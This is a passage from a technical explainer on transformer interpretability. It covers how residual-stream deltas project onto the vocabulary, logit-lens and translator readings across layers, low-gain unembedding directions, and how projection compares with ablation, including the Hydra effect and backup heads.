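In the table, "cup" leads "glass" entirely because of the low-gain direction. The direction with a gain of 10 rules out "Monday" and "seven" but leaves "cup" and "glass" tied. If nothing else contributed to the logits, the low-gain part would raise the probability of "cup" from 50% to 67%.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) reports that trained models work somewhat like this. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are likely, so the prediction depends on a small difference between two large logits. The study covered ten base models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Xu took each model's final state at the 128th token of 1,024 web documents. In the 5% of directions with the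 lowest gain, Xu replaced the state's component with its average over a separate set of documents. For comparison, Xu made random changes of the same length.

As expected, the low-gain changes moved the logits less than the random ones. But in every model, they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average and had several times the effect on the loss. The length of the score vector counts all tokens equally, although most of the vocabulary is implausible in any context. The few plausible tokens differ from one another mainly in directions along which the vocabulary as a whole varies little. If we take the difference between the vectors of the two most probable tokens, a random 5% of directions should contain about 5% of its squared length, but the lowest-gain 5% contained several times that much.

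Individual documents varied widely around the averages. The low-gain change altered the prediction more than the random changes did in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model. The 10% of documents with the largest excess loss accounted for most of the total excess.

So we can't dismiss a delta just because all its scores are small. Xu changed only the final state, so there were no later layers to alter the effect, and held the normalisation's scale fixed. The low-gain directions therefore affect the logits directly, as well as through the scale, as confidence neurons do. Vocabulary projection captures this direct effect, because projecting a delta onto the difference between "cup" and "glass" includes every direction, whatever its gain, but we can miss it if we look only at a ranked list or the overall size of the scores.

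### Why training allows it

The model applies $W_U$ only to the final state, so no earlier state has to give useful logits when multiplied by $W_U$. The output of layer 5 just has to help later layers produce a final state that does, at this position or a later one.

Suppose layer 5 detects a jazz musician and writes a vector $r$. A neuron in layer 20 activates when $r$ is present and writes the token vector for "trumpet". Projecting layer 5's delta would give an unreadable list. That result would be correct, because layer 5 has almost no direct effect on "trumpet", though its total effect, which includes its effect through layer 20, could still be large.

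A delta at "Davis" may also hold information that an attention head uses several words later. If we know which head reads it, we can apply that head's matrices first and score token $w$ by $u_w \cdot (W_O^h W_V^h \Delta)$, with the normalisation of the head's layer applied to $\Delta$ at a frozen scale. The result may be readable even if $W_U\Delta$ isn't.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, followed this process during the training of Pythia-410M, a small open model. The gradient at the final state is a combination of token vectors, because training raises the correct token's score and lowers the others. Its direction changes as it passes back through the network to earlier layers. They measured how much of the attention and MLP output matrices, which write the deltas, lies in the 50 directions where $W_U$ has the highest gain. The share started at about 5%, the level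 expected by chance, rose to 2.5 times that level at step 1,000, and fell to 1.3 times by the end of training at step 143,000. The gradients reaching these matrices also pointed most strongly toward the high-gain directions at around step 1,000.

OLMo-2-1B and Amber-7B showed the same rise and fall. Layers seem to learn to write toward the output tokens early in training, and later training seems to add much that doesn't point toward them. However, these measurements cover only the weights, and a layer's actual deltas also depend on which neurons and heads are active.

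### Attention sinks and use of context

Attention sinks provide the clearest known example of a delta that doesn't point toward any token. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so even when no token has useful information for it, the head must attend to some token, often the special one at the start of the text. What it copies from there should change the prediction as little as possible.

Cancedda found that the layer 3 MLP in Llama-2 13B writes a very long vector at the first position. This vector lies almost entirely in the "dark" subspace, Cancedda's name for the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least, and it stays in the residual stream until the last few layers remove it. When Cancedda filtered the MLP's output to keep only the more amplified directions, the model's loss stayed high until the filter also included the last 5%. Yet a token list for this vector would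 be based mostly on the small part of it outside the dark subspace.

Cancedda expected the dark subspace to hold information about the wider text and tested this by swapping dark components between texts at every position except the first. The swap no longer changed the average loss much, and Cancedda concluded that the subspace mainly serves attention sinks.

Newer experiments suggest that it also does what Cancedda originally expected. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) gave models 128 sequences, each made of 64 random tokens repeated once, so that the models could predict the second half by copying the first. They swapped the dark components between sequences over four consecutive layers, again leaving the first position alone. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell almost to zero when the swap began anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20. A control swap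 in directions of medium gain, chosen to raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount, left copying largely intact. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern more weakly.

They then asked questions with a passage that contradicts a well-known fact, to see whether a model preferred the passage's answer to the true one. For comparison, they asked factual questions without a passage. Here they shuffled the components in layers 20 to 23 between positions within a text. The table gives the share of questions on which the model preferred the target answer.

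| Model and test | Unchanged | Medium-gain shuffled | Low-gain shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, passage (NQ-Swap) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, passage (ConflictQA) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, no passage (Cities) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, passage (NQ-Swap) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, passage (ConflictQA) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no passage (Cities) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

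Qwen3-8B mostly stopped following the passage but could still recall facts, so it is unlikely that the shuffling simply damaged the output. The effect in Llama was much smaller, and in some earlier layers the medium-gain control did at least as much harm as the low-gain shuffle, perhaps because shuffling positions also destroys information about word order.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Most words in ordinary text can be predicted without copying from a distant passage, so the average loss can stay low even when a model becomes much worse at using context. Kuleshova and colleagues also found that the low-gain swaps barely changed the loss on ordinary text in most layers.

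### How much of a hidden state lies along token vectors

Several studies have measured how whole hidden states align with token vectors. Each state is a sum of deltas, so the results apply to single deltas only indirectly.

Wendler and colleagues tested whether Llama-2, which was trained mostly on English, "thinks" in English when it works in other languages. They gave it prompts such as four French words with Chinese translations, followed by the French word "fleur", and read the state at the last position with the logit lens. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese nor the English word for "flower" had a noticeable probability. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and that of the Chinese word overtook it near the end.

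They also compared the states of Llama-2 70B with the token vectors directly. Their measure, token energy, uses the cosine between a state $h$ and each token vector $u_t$:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{average over } t \text{ of } \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{average over } t, t' \text{ of } \cos^2(u_t, u_{t'})} .$$

A value of 100% means the state is as close to the token vectors as they typically are to one another. In the translation task, $E$ stayed around 20% until layer 70 of 80, then rose to about 30%. So on average, the last ten layers either added vectors closer to the tokens or removed parts further from them.

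The middle layers' token energy of 20% is harder to interpret than the rise. A random vector in 8,192 dimensions has an average squared cosine of 1/8,192 with any fixed direction, so its token energy depends on how similar the token vectors are to one another. If the typical cosine between two token vectors is 0.05, a random vector scores about 22%, and the middle layers' additions are no closer to the tokens than a random vector is. If the typical cosine is 0.02, a random vector scores about 55%, and the additions are less aligned with the tokens than a random vector is.

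The logit lens can also give confident readings when token energy is low. From layer 41 to layer 70, it concentrated its probability on only a few tokens, before the token energy rose. This model's normalised state has a length of about 90 (ignoring $\gamma$), and the average token vector has a length of 1.52. A cosine of 0.1 between them (an angle of 84 degrees) is therefore enough for a logit of about 14.

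Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. On this view, "flower" comes first because it is the nearest token to a vector that doesn't match any word. A layer that helps build this concept could have "flower" at the top of its list without translating anything into English. The experiments show that an English token can lead in the middle layers when the model's answer is Chinese, but they don't prove the concept interpretation.

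Ruscio and Thompson measured the share of a state's squared length that lies in the 50 directions where $W_U$ has the highest gain. At the median layer, this share was 15% to 16% in four transformers from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, a randomly oriented state would average 1.2%. States in the middle of the network are therefore much more concentrated in these directions than chance would predict, but about 84% of their squared length lies elsewhere. Ruscio and Thompson did not centre $W_U$, so some of the 16% may be a shift that applies equally to every token's logit.

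In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) asked whether the directions in which states vary most across prompts are also the directions that matter for the prediction. The study covers 18 models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. For each prompt, Guda measured the angle at every layer between the main axes of variation and the unembedding vector of the token that the model finally predicts. Across ten instruction-tuned models, the angle averaged 83.8 to 86.7 degrees, depending on the set of prompts, and fell to between 73 and 82 degrees at the last layer. Guda argues that models keep most of their variation at right angles to the prediction so that the variation doesn't interfere with it.

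Nearly all pairs of directions are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so an angle of 84 degrees is less remarkable than it sounds. With 4,096 dimensions, we should expect a random direction to make an angle of about 89 degrees with a single axis, 87 with the space spanned by ten axes, and 84 with the space spanned by fifty. Guda's averages could therefore indicate more alignment than chance or slightly less, depending on how many axes we count. They support the claim that a state's largest variations mostly don't point toward the predicted token, but they are weaker evidence that training pushes those variations away from it.

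### Embedding or unembedding matrix

The choice between projecting a layer's delta onto $W_E$ and onto $W_U$ should depend more on the question than on the layer. Even layer 1, which has just received the input embeddings, directly affects the logits through $W_U$, so $W_U$ is the matrix for measuring that effect. $W_E$ is better for checking whether a head has copied information about an earlier word.

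Scores from $W_U$ are contributions to logits, so computing them requires the frozen scale and $\gamma$. The model never uses $W_E$ to score anything, so scores from it have no natural unit and the final normalisation does not apply. Cosine similarity is therefore better for $W_E$, and it also stops tokens with long vectors from dominating the list.

In a model with separate input and output matrices, projecting a delta with $W_E$ and with $W_U$ can give entirely different lists of tokens, because a token's input and output vectors may have little in common, as in OLMo-1B. If, for example, an early layer's delta at "Davis" gives "Miles" under $W_E$ and nothing recognisable under $W_U$, the layer has probably recorded the preceding word without yet affecting the prediction much.

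Tied weights leave only one matrix to project onto, but they make the resulting list of tokens ambiguous. If "Miles" comes first, the delta could represent a word from the input or raise that word as the next token. It raises the word's score either way, but later layers may use the information for something else and cancel the increase. The same ambiguity affects the embedding. Apart from the effect of $\gamma$, the dot product of a token's embedding with itself is always positive, so a tied model starts by raising the score of the word it has just read. Later layers usually have to outweigh this increase, since text seldom repeats a word immediately. If an early delta has the current word at the bottom of its list, it may be offsetting the increase from the embedding.

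Even with tied weights, the two projections can rank tokens differently, because $\gamma$ applies only to the output. A useful first check is whether the top tokens already appear in the prompt.

Sometimes a layer's addition can't be read with either the embedding or the unembedding matrix. Llama-2 has separate matrices, and Cancedda removed only the parts of the residual stream that have low gain in both. In the 13B version, this did more damage than removing random directions until about layer 20 to 25 of 40. Much of the damage probably comes from losing the attention sink, which has no meaning in terms of tokens.

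### Controls for a token list

The simplest control is to project random vectors with the same length as the delta, using the same scale and $\gamma$. One matrix multiplication can project a thousand of them. The results show how high the top score gets by chance, and how often the top tokens appear to share a theme. If the scores for 50,000 tokens were independent and normally distributed, about one random vector in a hundred would have a top score more than 5.1 standard deviations above the mean. Real token vectors cluster, so projecting random vectors is more reliable than this estimate.

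Comparing a delta with random vectors is a weak test if the layer's deltas generally favour certain tokens. Comparing it with deltas from the same layer on unrelated prompts is stricter. If "the" and "," come first for every prompt, their ranking mostly reflects the layer's average output rather than this prompt. Subtracting the layer's average delta before projecting removes that average's effect.

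Shuffling the tokens measures how often a reader finds themes by coincidence. We keep the scores but assign the token names at random, then ask someone to look for themes without telling them which lists are real. Shuffling also breaks up clusters of related words, so themes should be rarer in shuffled lists than in lists from random vectors. The difference between these two controls measures how much apparent meaning comes from the clustering of token vectors alone. Themes are evidence about the delta only if they occur more often in the real lists than in both controls.

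The result of a comparison can depend on what we hold equal, particularly when we edit the model instead of only reading it. Ruscio and Thompson weakened all the output matrices along a direction built from the token vectors of capitals, continents and chemical elements. They first compared this with weakening the matrices along random directions at the same nominal strength. But an edit changes a matrix more if the matrix writes strongly in that direction, so the random edits might have been smaller. They repeated the test on versions of Pythia-410M, scaling every random edit to match the size of the token-based one. The token-based edit lowered the log-probability of the target words by 3.8 to 4.1, compared with averages of 0.02 to 0.03 for random directions and 0.04 to 0.15 for low-gain ones. Some individual low-gain directions lowered it by as much as 1.0, so it is important to average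 over several random draws.

A ranking doesn't show the size of the scores, so a token list should also include the top score in logits, the standard deviation of the scores over the vocabulary, and the delta's contribution to the logit difference between the model's two most probable tokens. The standard deviation shows whether the delta has much effect across the vocabulary. The contribution to the logit difference reveals deltas like the low-gain part of the "cup" and "glass" example, which have little effect across the vocabulary but still determine the prediction.

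## What the projections show about prediction across layers

To see how a prediction develops, researchers measure the delta or the residual stream at every layer, average the measurements over many texts and plot them against depth. Most of these studies find that the last layers write long vectors that bring the model's final prediction to the top of the ranking. The earlier layers' contribution is harder to establish, partly because the result depends on the method used to read them.

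### Measuring a delta at every depth

The *relative size* of a delta is its length divided by the length of the stream it joins, $\lVert\Delta_\ell\rVert / \lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert$. The *cosine* similarity between the delta and that stream is positive if the delta reinforces what the stream already contains and negative if it partly cancels it. The *projected score* of the final token, the one the model ends up ranking first, is the delta's contribution to that token's logit, computed by direct logit attribution. The *change in rank* is the difference between that token's rank before and after the layer, found by applying a lens to the whole stream at each point.

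For the two-dimensional example, which predicts A, the values are:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative size | 2.55 | 1.14 |
| Cosine with the stream | −0.20 | 0.67 |
| Projected score of A | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Rank of A, before and after | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Layer 1 has the larger relative size but the smaller projected score. The projected score depends on a delta's absolute length because we divide every delta by the same frozen scale. Relative size tends to fall with depth, even when all deltas are equally long, because the stream keeps growing. If 80 layers wrote perpendicular deltas of equal length, and we ignored the embedding, the second delta would be as long as the stream it joins, the 41st would be 16% as long, and the 80th 11%. A's rank never changes, even though layer 2 contributes most of A's lead over B.

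Studies of rank often apply a *translator* to the residual stream before the unembedding matrix, because an earlier layer may hold information in different coordinates from the final one. The translator is a map $\tilde h_\ell = (I + A_\ell)h_\ell + b_\ell$, trained separately for each layer to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. When $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are zero, the translator leaves $h_\ell$ unchanged and the method is the same as the logit lens.

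### Three phases in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2

Lombardo and colleagues trained translators for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 226 million tokens of web text, articles and code. They then measured the deltas and the final token's rank on separate text, and divided each network into three phases.

The boundaries between the phases are computed from the translators. For each layer, $A_\ell$ is decomposed into singular directions, and only the directions in the stream that the translator corrects most strongly are kept, between 5% and 15% of the total. The similarity of these directions from one layer to the next rises with depth, levels off and finally falls. One straight line is drawn from the start of this curve to its middle, and another from the middle to the end. Each boundary is the layer where the curve lies farthest from one of these lines.

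| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of layers | 20% | 59% | 21% |
| Absolute cosine of delta and stream | in between | lowest in 7 of 8 models | highest in all 8 |
| Number of directions the deltas spread over | growing | highest in all 8 | falling in 7 of 8 |
| Length of deltas | growing | growing | growing sharply, up to tenfold |
| Final token ranked first, with translator | from 20% to 35% of positions | rising to about 56% | still rising |
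| Final token ranked first, with logit lens | about 1% | 3–10% | 30–50% |

In phase 1, the deltas add new directions to the stream, and the final token is often among the translator's top candidates. Lombardo and colleagues call this phase "Seeding Multiplexing" because they think the layers write several candidates into overlapping directions. In phase 2, "Hoisting Overriding", the stream stops spreading into new directions, and the final token gradually moves ahead of the other candidates. In phase 3, "Focal Convergence", the deltas are long and concentrated in fewer directions, and the logit lens begins to recover the answer. MLPs write longer vectors than attention in this phase in both model families. In phase 1, MLP outputs are clearly longer only in Qwen2.5, where they are 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as attention outputs.

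Deeper models mainly have a longer middle phase (phase 2). For each extra layer, phase 2 grows by 0.89 layers in Qwen2.5 and 0.62 in OLMo2, while phase 3 grows by 0 and 0.11. These slopes are fitted to few points, because there are only eight models across the two families.

The measurements are more convincing than the division into exactly three phases, because the line-drawing method always finds one boundary in each half of the network, whatever the shape of the curve, and the translators' accuracy rises smoothly across both boundaries. The final fall in similarity may be partly an artefact, because a translator near the output has little left to correct, and the leading directions of a nearly zero matrix can depend on chance variation in training.

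We should also be careful with the claim that layer 1 already introduces the right candidate. Lombardo and colleagues report the translator's success rate at layer 1 as about 20% in one place and 28–33% in another. A translator can achieve some of that success by learning which words usually follow the current one, without using anything the layer adds. Training a translator on the embedding alone would show how much of the success comes from this.

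### A change halfway through Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found the main change near the middle of the network. They worked mostly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The size of the deltas relative to the stream stayed fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Growth in the stream would make the relative size decline gradually, so it doesn't explain the sudden drop.

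The cosine began near zero, was positive for some layers, and then stayed mostly negative until it turned positive at about the same depth, in the middle. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as a switch from erasing features to strengthening them. They caution that a layer can erase one feature while writing another, and that the cosine then does not show the new one. In the two-dimensional example, layer 1 has a negative cosine but makes the stream more than twice as long, so a delta with a negative cosine can do more than erase.

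They also skipped layers one at a time and recorded how much the later deltas changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the later deltas little, but it affected the output about as much as skipping an earlier layer. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier positions had little effect at later positions, except for some layers at the very top. Layers in the second half therefore seem to work on the prediction at their own position, mostly independently of each other. This helps projection, because the less later layers respond to a delta, the closer its direct effect is to its total effect.

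The logit lens readings started to approach the final prediction at about the same depth as these other changes. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mainly adjusts the output probabilities, and that models use their depth inefficiently. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, but Qwen 3 32B used all its layers, though the early ones contributed less than the late ones.

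In Qwen2.5, the changes happen at different layers. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, recorded the layers where the average cosine turns positive, where the logit lens's divergence from the final probabilities falls below half its maximum, and where more than 30% of its top five tokens match those of the output. The table gives their results for instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, with layers numbered from 0.

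| Model size | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Divergence halves | Top-five overlap passes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| 7B | 28 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| 14B | 48 | 32 | 41 | 45 |
| 32B | 64 | 46 | 58 | 60 |

In the 14B model, the deltas reinforce the residual stream for 13 layers before the overlap passes 30%. In all four models, the overlap passes 30% with one to four layers left, which fits Lombardo and colleagues' finding that the last phase hardly grows with model depth. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens thresholds are unstable. For example, in a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the divergence halved at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layer 20 on another dataset.

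Small relative deltas and similar states do not show that layers contribute nothing. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) combines the similarity of all pairs of layers into one number, which equals the number of layers $L$ if the states are unrelated and 1 if they are the same apart from rotation and scale. Because each state contains the previous one, this number is only $2L/(L+1)$, always below 2, even if every layer adds an uncorrelated vector of the same typical size. Fifteen of the 16 models tested scored 20–44% below this reference, largely because their deltas are correlated with each other. Each correlated delta can still be necessary. Csordás and colleagues themselves compared 132 models and found that deeper ones perform better even after accounting for width.

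### Early guesses and late answers

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) uses translators to follow predictions through GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. The prompts were Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. About 80% of those early top predictions were replaced by the final layer. Gupta and colleagues call this process "guess-then-refine", in which the model starts with common words and replaces them as it takes in context.

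Some tokens become the top-ranked prediction at much earlier layers than others. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, words such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it at about layer 20. When Pythia correctly recalled a fact with a three-token answer, the first token reached the top rank around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The later tokens are easier to predict once the first is in the text.

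In early layers, by contrast, the logit lens's top tokens are mostly outside the thousand most frequent, as one would expect from a nearly arbitrary ranking, since most of the vocabulary is rare tokens. To check whether the translators caused the preference for common words, Gupta and colleagues trained a new one for Pythia that gave "the" a thousandth of its usual weight, but "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers.

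That makes a simple training bias unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the model itself predicts "the". If a state contains little information about the next token, a translator does best by predicting overall word frequencies. The frequent tokens may therefore reflect what a linear map can predict from the state, rather than a prediction made by any layer.

Gupta and colleagues also used an intervention to check the translators' results. In multiple-choice questions, the translators ranked the valid options at the top by about the middle of the network, and the choice between them came later. The researchers then took the last position's state from a prompt that asks whether a review is positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer into a question with the options A to D. Pythia still answered with a letter when the state was inserted at an early layer, but answered "positive"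 or "negative" when it was inserted at a later one. The layer where the answer changed matched the translators' estimate in three of the four models, but in Llama3-8B the estimate was too late.

### Refinement or late conversion

These results support two accounts of the middle layers. In the refinement account, every layer improves the model's current prediction of the next token. In the late-conversion account, the middle layers compute in a form that $W_U$ cannot decode, and the last layers turn the result into token scores. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes a version of late conversion in which an initial stage combines word fragments and a long stage then builds features. During this long stage, the prediction of the next token improves little, even though simple classifiers can extract more and more information from the stream. Later stages convert the features into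 predictions and sharpen those predictions.

If the refinement hypothesis is right, deltas at all depths should tend to raise the final token's projected score. Under the late conversion hypothesis, that score should stay near zero until the last layers and then jump. The logit lens shows something like this jump, with a rise from 1% to 30–50% in Lombardo and colleagues' models. But translators applied to the same states show a steady rise from the first layer.

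The logit lens can make a gradual process look sudden because it misses information that the stream holds in different coordinates. *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (Kongmanee, 2025) likewise notes that the correct answer may be decodable from a layer even when the logit lens gives a poor reading there. A lens with a trained translator can make a sudden process look gradual. The translator is trained to predict the final token from anything in the stream, so it may map a "jazz musician" feature to "trumpet" before the model has done so.

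Oskin gives an example that supports parts of both accounts. His model continues a passage about "the best of times" with "worst". With the logit lens, the components responsible are readable only in layers 9 to 11. With translators, they are readable from layer 3, where an MLP unit already promotes "worst". The late start was therefore partly an artefact of the coordinates the logit lens uses. But a unit in layer 5 decodes to "opposite", a step towards the answer rather than a candidate for the next word, and "worst" ranks first only in the last three layers.

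Measurements that use no vocabulary matrix avoid this problem. When Csordás and colleagues skipped early layers, the computations in later layers changed, while skipping layers in the second half mostly affected the output. This is evidence that layers at different depths do different jobs, rather than all refining the prediction. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, the second stage lasts for half the network, which is too long for a brief conversion at the end. The near-perpendicular deltas in the middle phase are weaker evidence, because random vectors in so many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

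Arithmetic is a more specific example of computation that doesn't take the form of token scores. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that models represent the numbers they add as points on a helix, a spiral with one steadily increasing value and several repeating cycles. The researchers fitted the helix on 80% of the numbers and used the fit to replace the model's internal vectors for the other 20%. These replacements worked better than ones from a standard method of compressing the vectors, while a helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order did not work. Removing the helix directions from the stream harmed addition about as much as ablating the entire layer. A delta that moves a number along the helix can therefore be essential to the sum without raising the score of the answer token.

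The safer working assumption when projecting deltas onto $W_U$ is that conversion to token scores happens late. Information about the answer accumulates early, but much of it produces no readable token score until late in the network.

### Where a fact is recalled

A late layer can have a large projected score even if the model did not compute the answer there. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) traced what happens when a model completes a statement about a named subject. MLPs in the lower layers first add many of the subject's attributes to the residual stream at the subject's position. Attention in later layers then extracts the attribute that completes the statement. To find the important connections, the researchers blocked attention between chosen positions in several consecutive layers at once, because information could otherwise pass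 through a neighbouring layer.

On this account, early MLPs processing "Miles Davis plays the" add facts about the musician to the stream at "Davis", possibly including his instrument. A later attention head then moves "trumpet" to the position of "the". If we project the deltas at "the", this head's layer gets a large score, which correctly measures its direct effect. The early MLPs' deltas at "Davis" have exactly zero direct effect, because the model doesn't unembed that stream to predict the word after "the". A better translator would not change this. Splitting the head's output by source position would at least show how much of it came from "Davis".

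The late head may still do more than copy, since *Dissecting Recall* reports that attention heads often encode links between subjects and attributes in their weights. The first step also differs between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token. In both cases, the projection at the final position does not show what the early layers contribute.

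Phase 3 deltas are longer than those in the middle of the network, so they would produce larger scores even if they pointed no more directly at the answer. This adds to the impression that answers arise late.

Sometimes a late layer computes the answer. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) describes GPT2-Medium naming the capital of Poland. After layer 18, the stream at the last position still represents "Poland", and the MLP in layer 19 replaces it with the answer. When the researchers added that MLP's output vector to the stream in unrelated contexts ending with a different word, it could apply the same operation to the new word. This suggests that the vector encodes the step from a country to its capital and does not just copy a finished answer. A high projected score for "Warsaw" in layer 19 would fit either explanation.

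## Comparing projections with ablation: direct effects, repair and erasure

If a layer's output has a projected score of 3 for "Warsaw", it adds 3 to that token's final logit, but the logit wouldn't necessarily fall by 3 without the layer. Researchers measure how far it would fall by ablating the layer, which means replacing its output with something else and rerunning all the later layers. The two measurements often differ, sometimes even on whether a layer matters at all, mainly because later layers respond to the ablation.

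### Direct, indirect and total effects

Suppose a component adds the vector $v$ to the residual stream in a normal run, and we replace $v$ with another vector, $\tilde v$. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes the consequences with three terms from causal inference. In the version below, we subtract the logits after the replacement from the normal logits, so a positive effect means the component raised the token's logit.

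- The *total effect* is the difference when we replace $v$ and let every later component recompute its output.
- The *direct effect* is the difference when we replace $v$ but hold every other component's output at its value in the normal run.
- The *indirect effect* is the difference when we keep $v$ but give the later components the outputs they had after the replacement.

With the scale frozen, and leaving out LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean, the direct effect on the logits is

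$$\mathrm{DE} = W_U\left(\gamma \odot \frac{v - \tilde v}{s}\right),$$

which is the projected score of $v$ minus the projected score of $\tilde v$. If $\tilde v$ is the zero vector, its score is zero, so direct logit attribution gives the direct effect relative to zero. The total effect is then exactly the sum of the direct and indirect effects, because the final state is a sum of outputs. If the final normalisation recomputes its divisor, the change in scale adds a further term.

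The choice of baseline, $\tilde v$, can change the measured direct effect a lot. In the two-dimensional example, layer 2 wrote (4, −1) and contributed 1.0 to A's lead over B. Suppose its average output over many prompts is (3, −1). Relative to that average, its direct effect on the lead is only 0.2, because the average already includes most of the vector it wrote. Of the 1.0 that the layer contributes to the final lead, 0.2 is therefore specific to this prompt.

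### Three small cases

The following cases show how much direct and total effects can differ. Each concerns the score of a single token, without normalisation, and uses zero as the baseline.

In the conversion case, a layer writes a vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero, and a later layer responds to the vector by adding 2 to the token's score. In the erasure case, a layer adds 1 to the score, and a later layer removes 0.9 in response. In the backup case, a layer adds 1, and a later layer would add 0.8 if that contribution were missing.

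| Case | Score in the normal run | Score after ablation | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Erasure | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Backup | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

Projection misses the layer entirely in the conversion case. Under erasure and backup, it makes the layer look much more important than ablation does.

Erasure and backup have nearly the same direct and total effects, but we can tell them apart by also projecting the later layer, which scores −0.9 under erasure and 0 under backup in the normal run. Projecting every layer would therefore reveal the eraser but not the backup, which appears only when we ablate something. We would still need an intervention to show that the eraser is responding to the earlier layer.

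### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues compared projection with ablation in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a set of factual statements with the ending left off, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each attention and MLP block, they projected the output at the last position onto the vocabulary and recorded the centred score of the model's top token. They then ablated the block by replacing its output with its output on another prompt, and measured the change in that token's centred logit. They averaged this change over 15 replacement prompts, though it varied considerably from one to the next.

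The projected impact was larger than the impact measured by ablation for most prompts and layers, even though ablation removes the block's direct contribution and can also disrupt later layers that rely on it. The two measurements correlated poorly except in late layers. The early layers resembled the conversion case, with large total effects and almost no direct effect.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention block at a time and projected the outputs of the later blocks again. In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute substantially more to the top token, while other attention blocks barely changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. Many late MLPs lower the top token's score in the normal run, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

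For each ablation, the researchers also added up the changes in the later blocks' projected scores and compared the sum with the ablated block's direct effect. A straight line fit best for attention in layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. The slope was below 1 at every layer after layer 13, so later blocks made up for only part of the loss. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, they restored about 70% of it. At that rate, ablating a block with a projected score of 2 would lower the token's logit by about 0.6.

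Later attention blocks contributed more to the response when the ablated layer was early. When layer 23 was ablated, nearly all of the response came from MLPs that lowered the top token less than before. Most of the apparent repair at that depth is therefore reduced suppression, and no other component replaces what the ablated block contributed.

This experiment covers one model and one kind of prompt, and it ablates all the heads in an attention block together. Studies of single heads provide more detail.

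### Backup heads and copy suppression

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had already found heads in GPT-2 Small that compensate for others. They studied sentences like the earlier example "John and Mary went to the shops, John gave a bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". On average, the model gave the correct name a logit 3.56 higher than the other name's.

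To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which replaces a component's output only along chosen routes through the network. They replaced each head's output along the routes to the logits that pass through no other attention head. This measures slightly more than the direct effect, since the outputs of later MLPs can still change. Three heads stood out, and they called these name movers because they attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Yet ablating all three together reduced the logit difference between the two names by only 5%.

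After this ablation, other heads contributed to the correct name. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest contributions and called them backup name movers. Four closely resemble name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mainly copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, add that on more varied text, backup heads sometimes move names without any ablation.

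Wang and colleagues suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues also found redundancy in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

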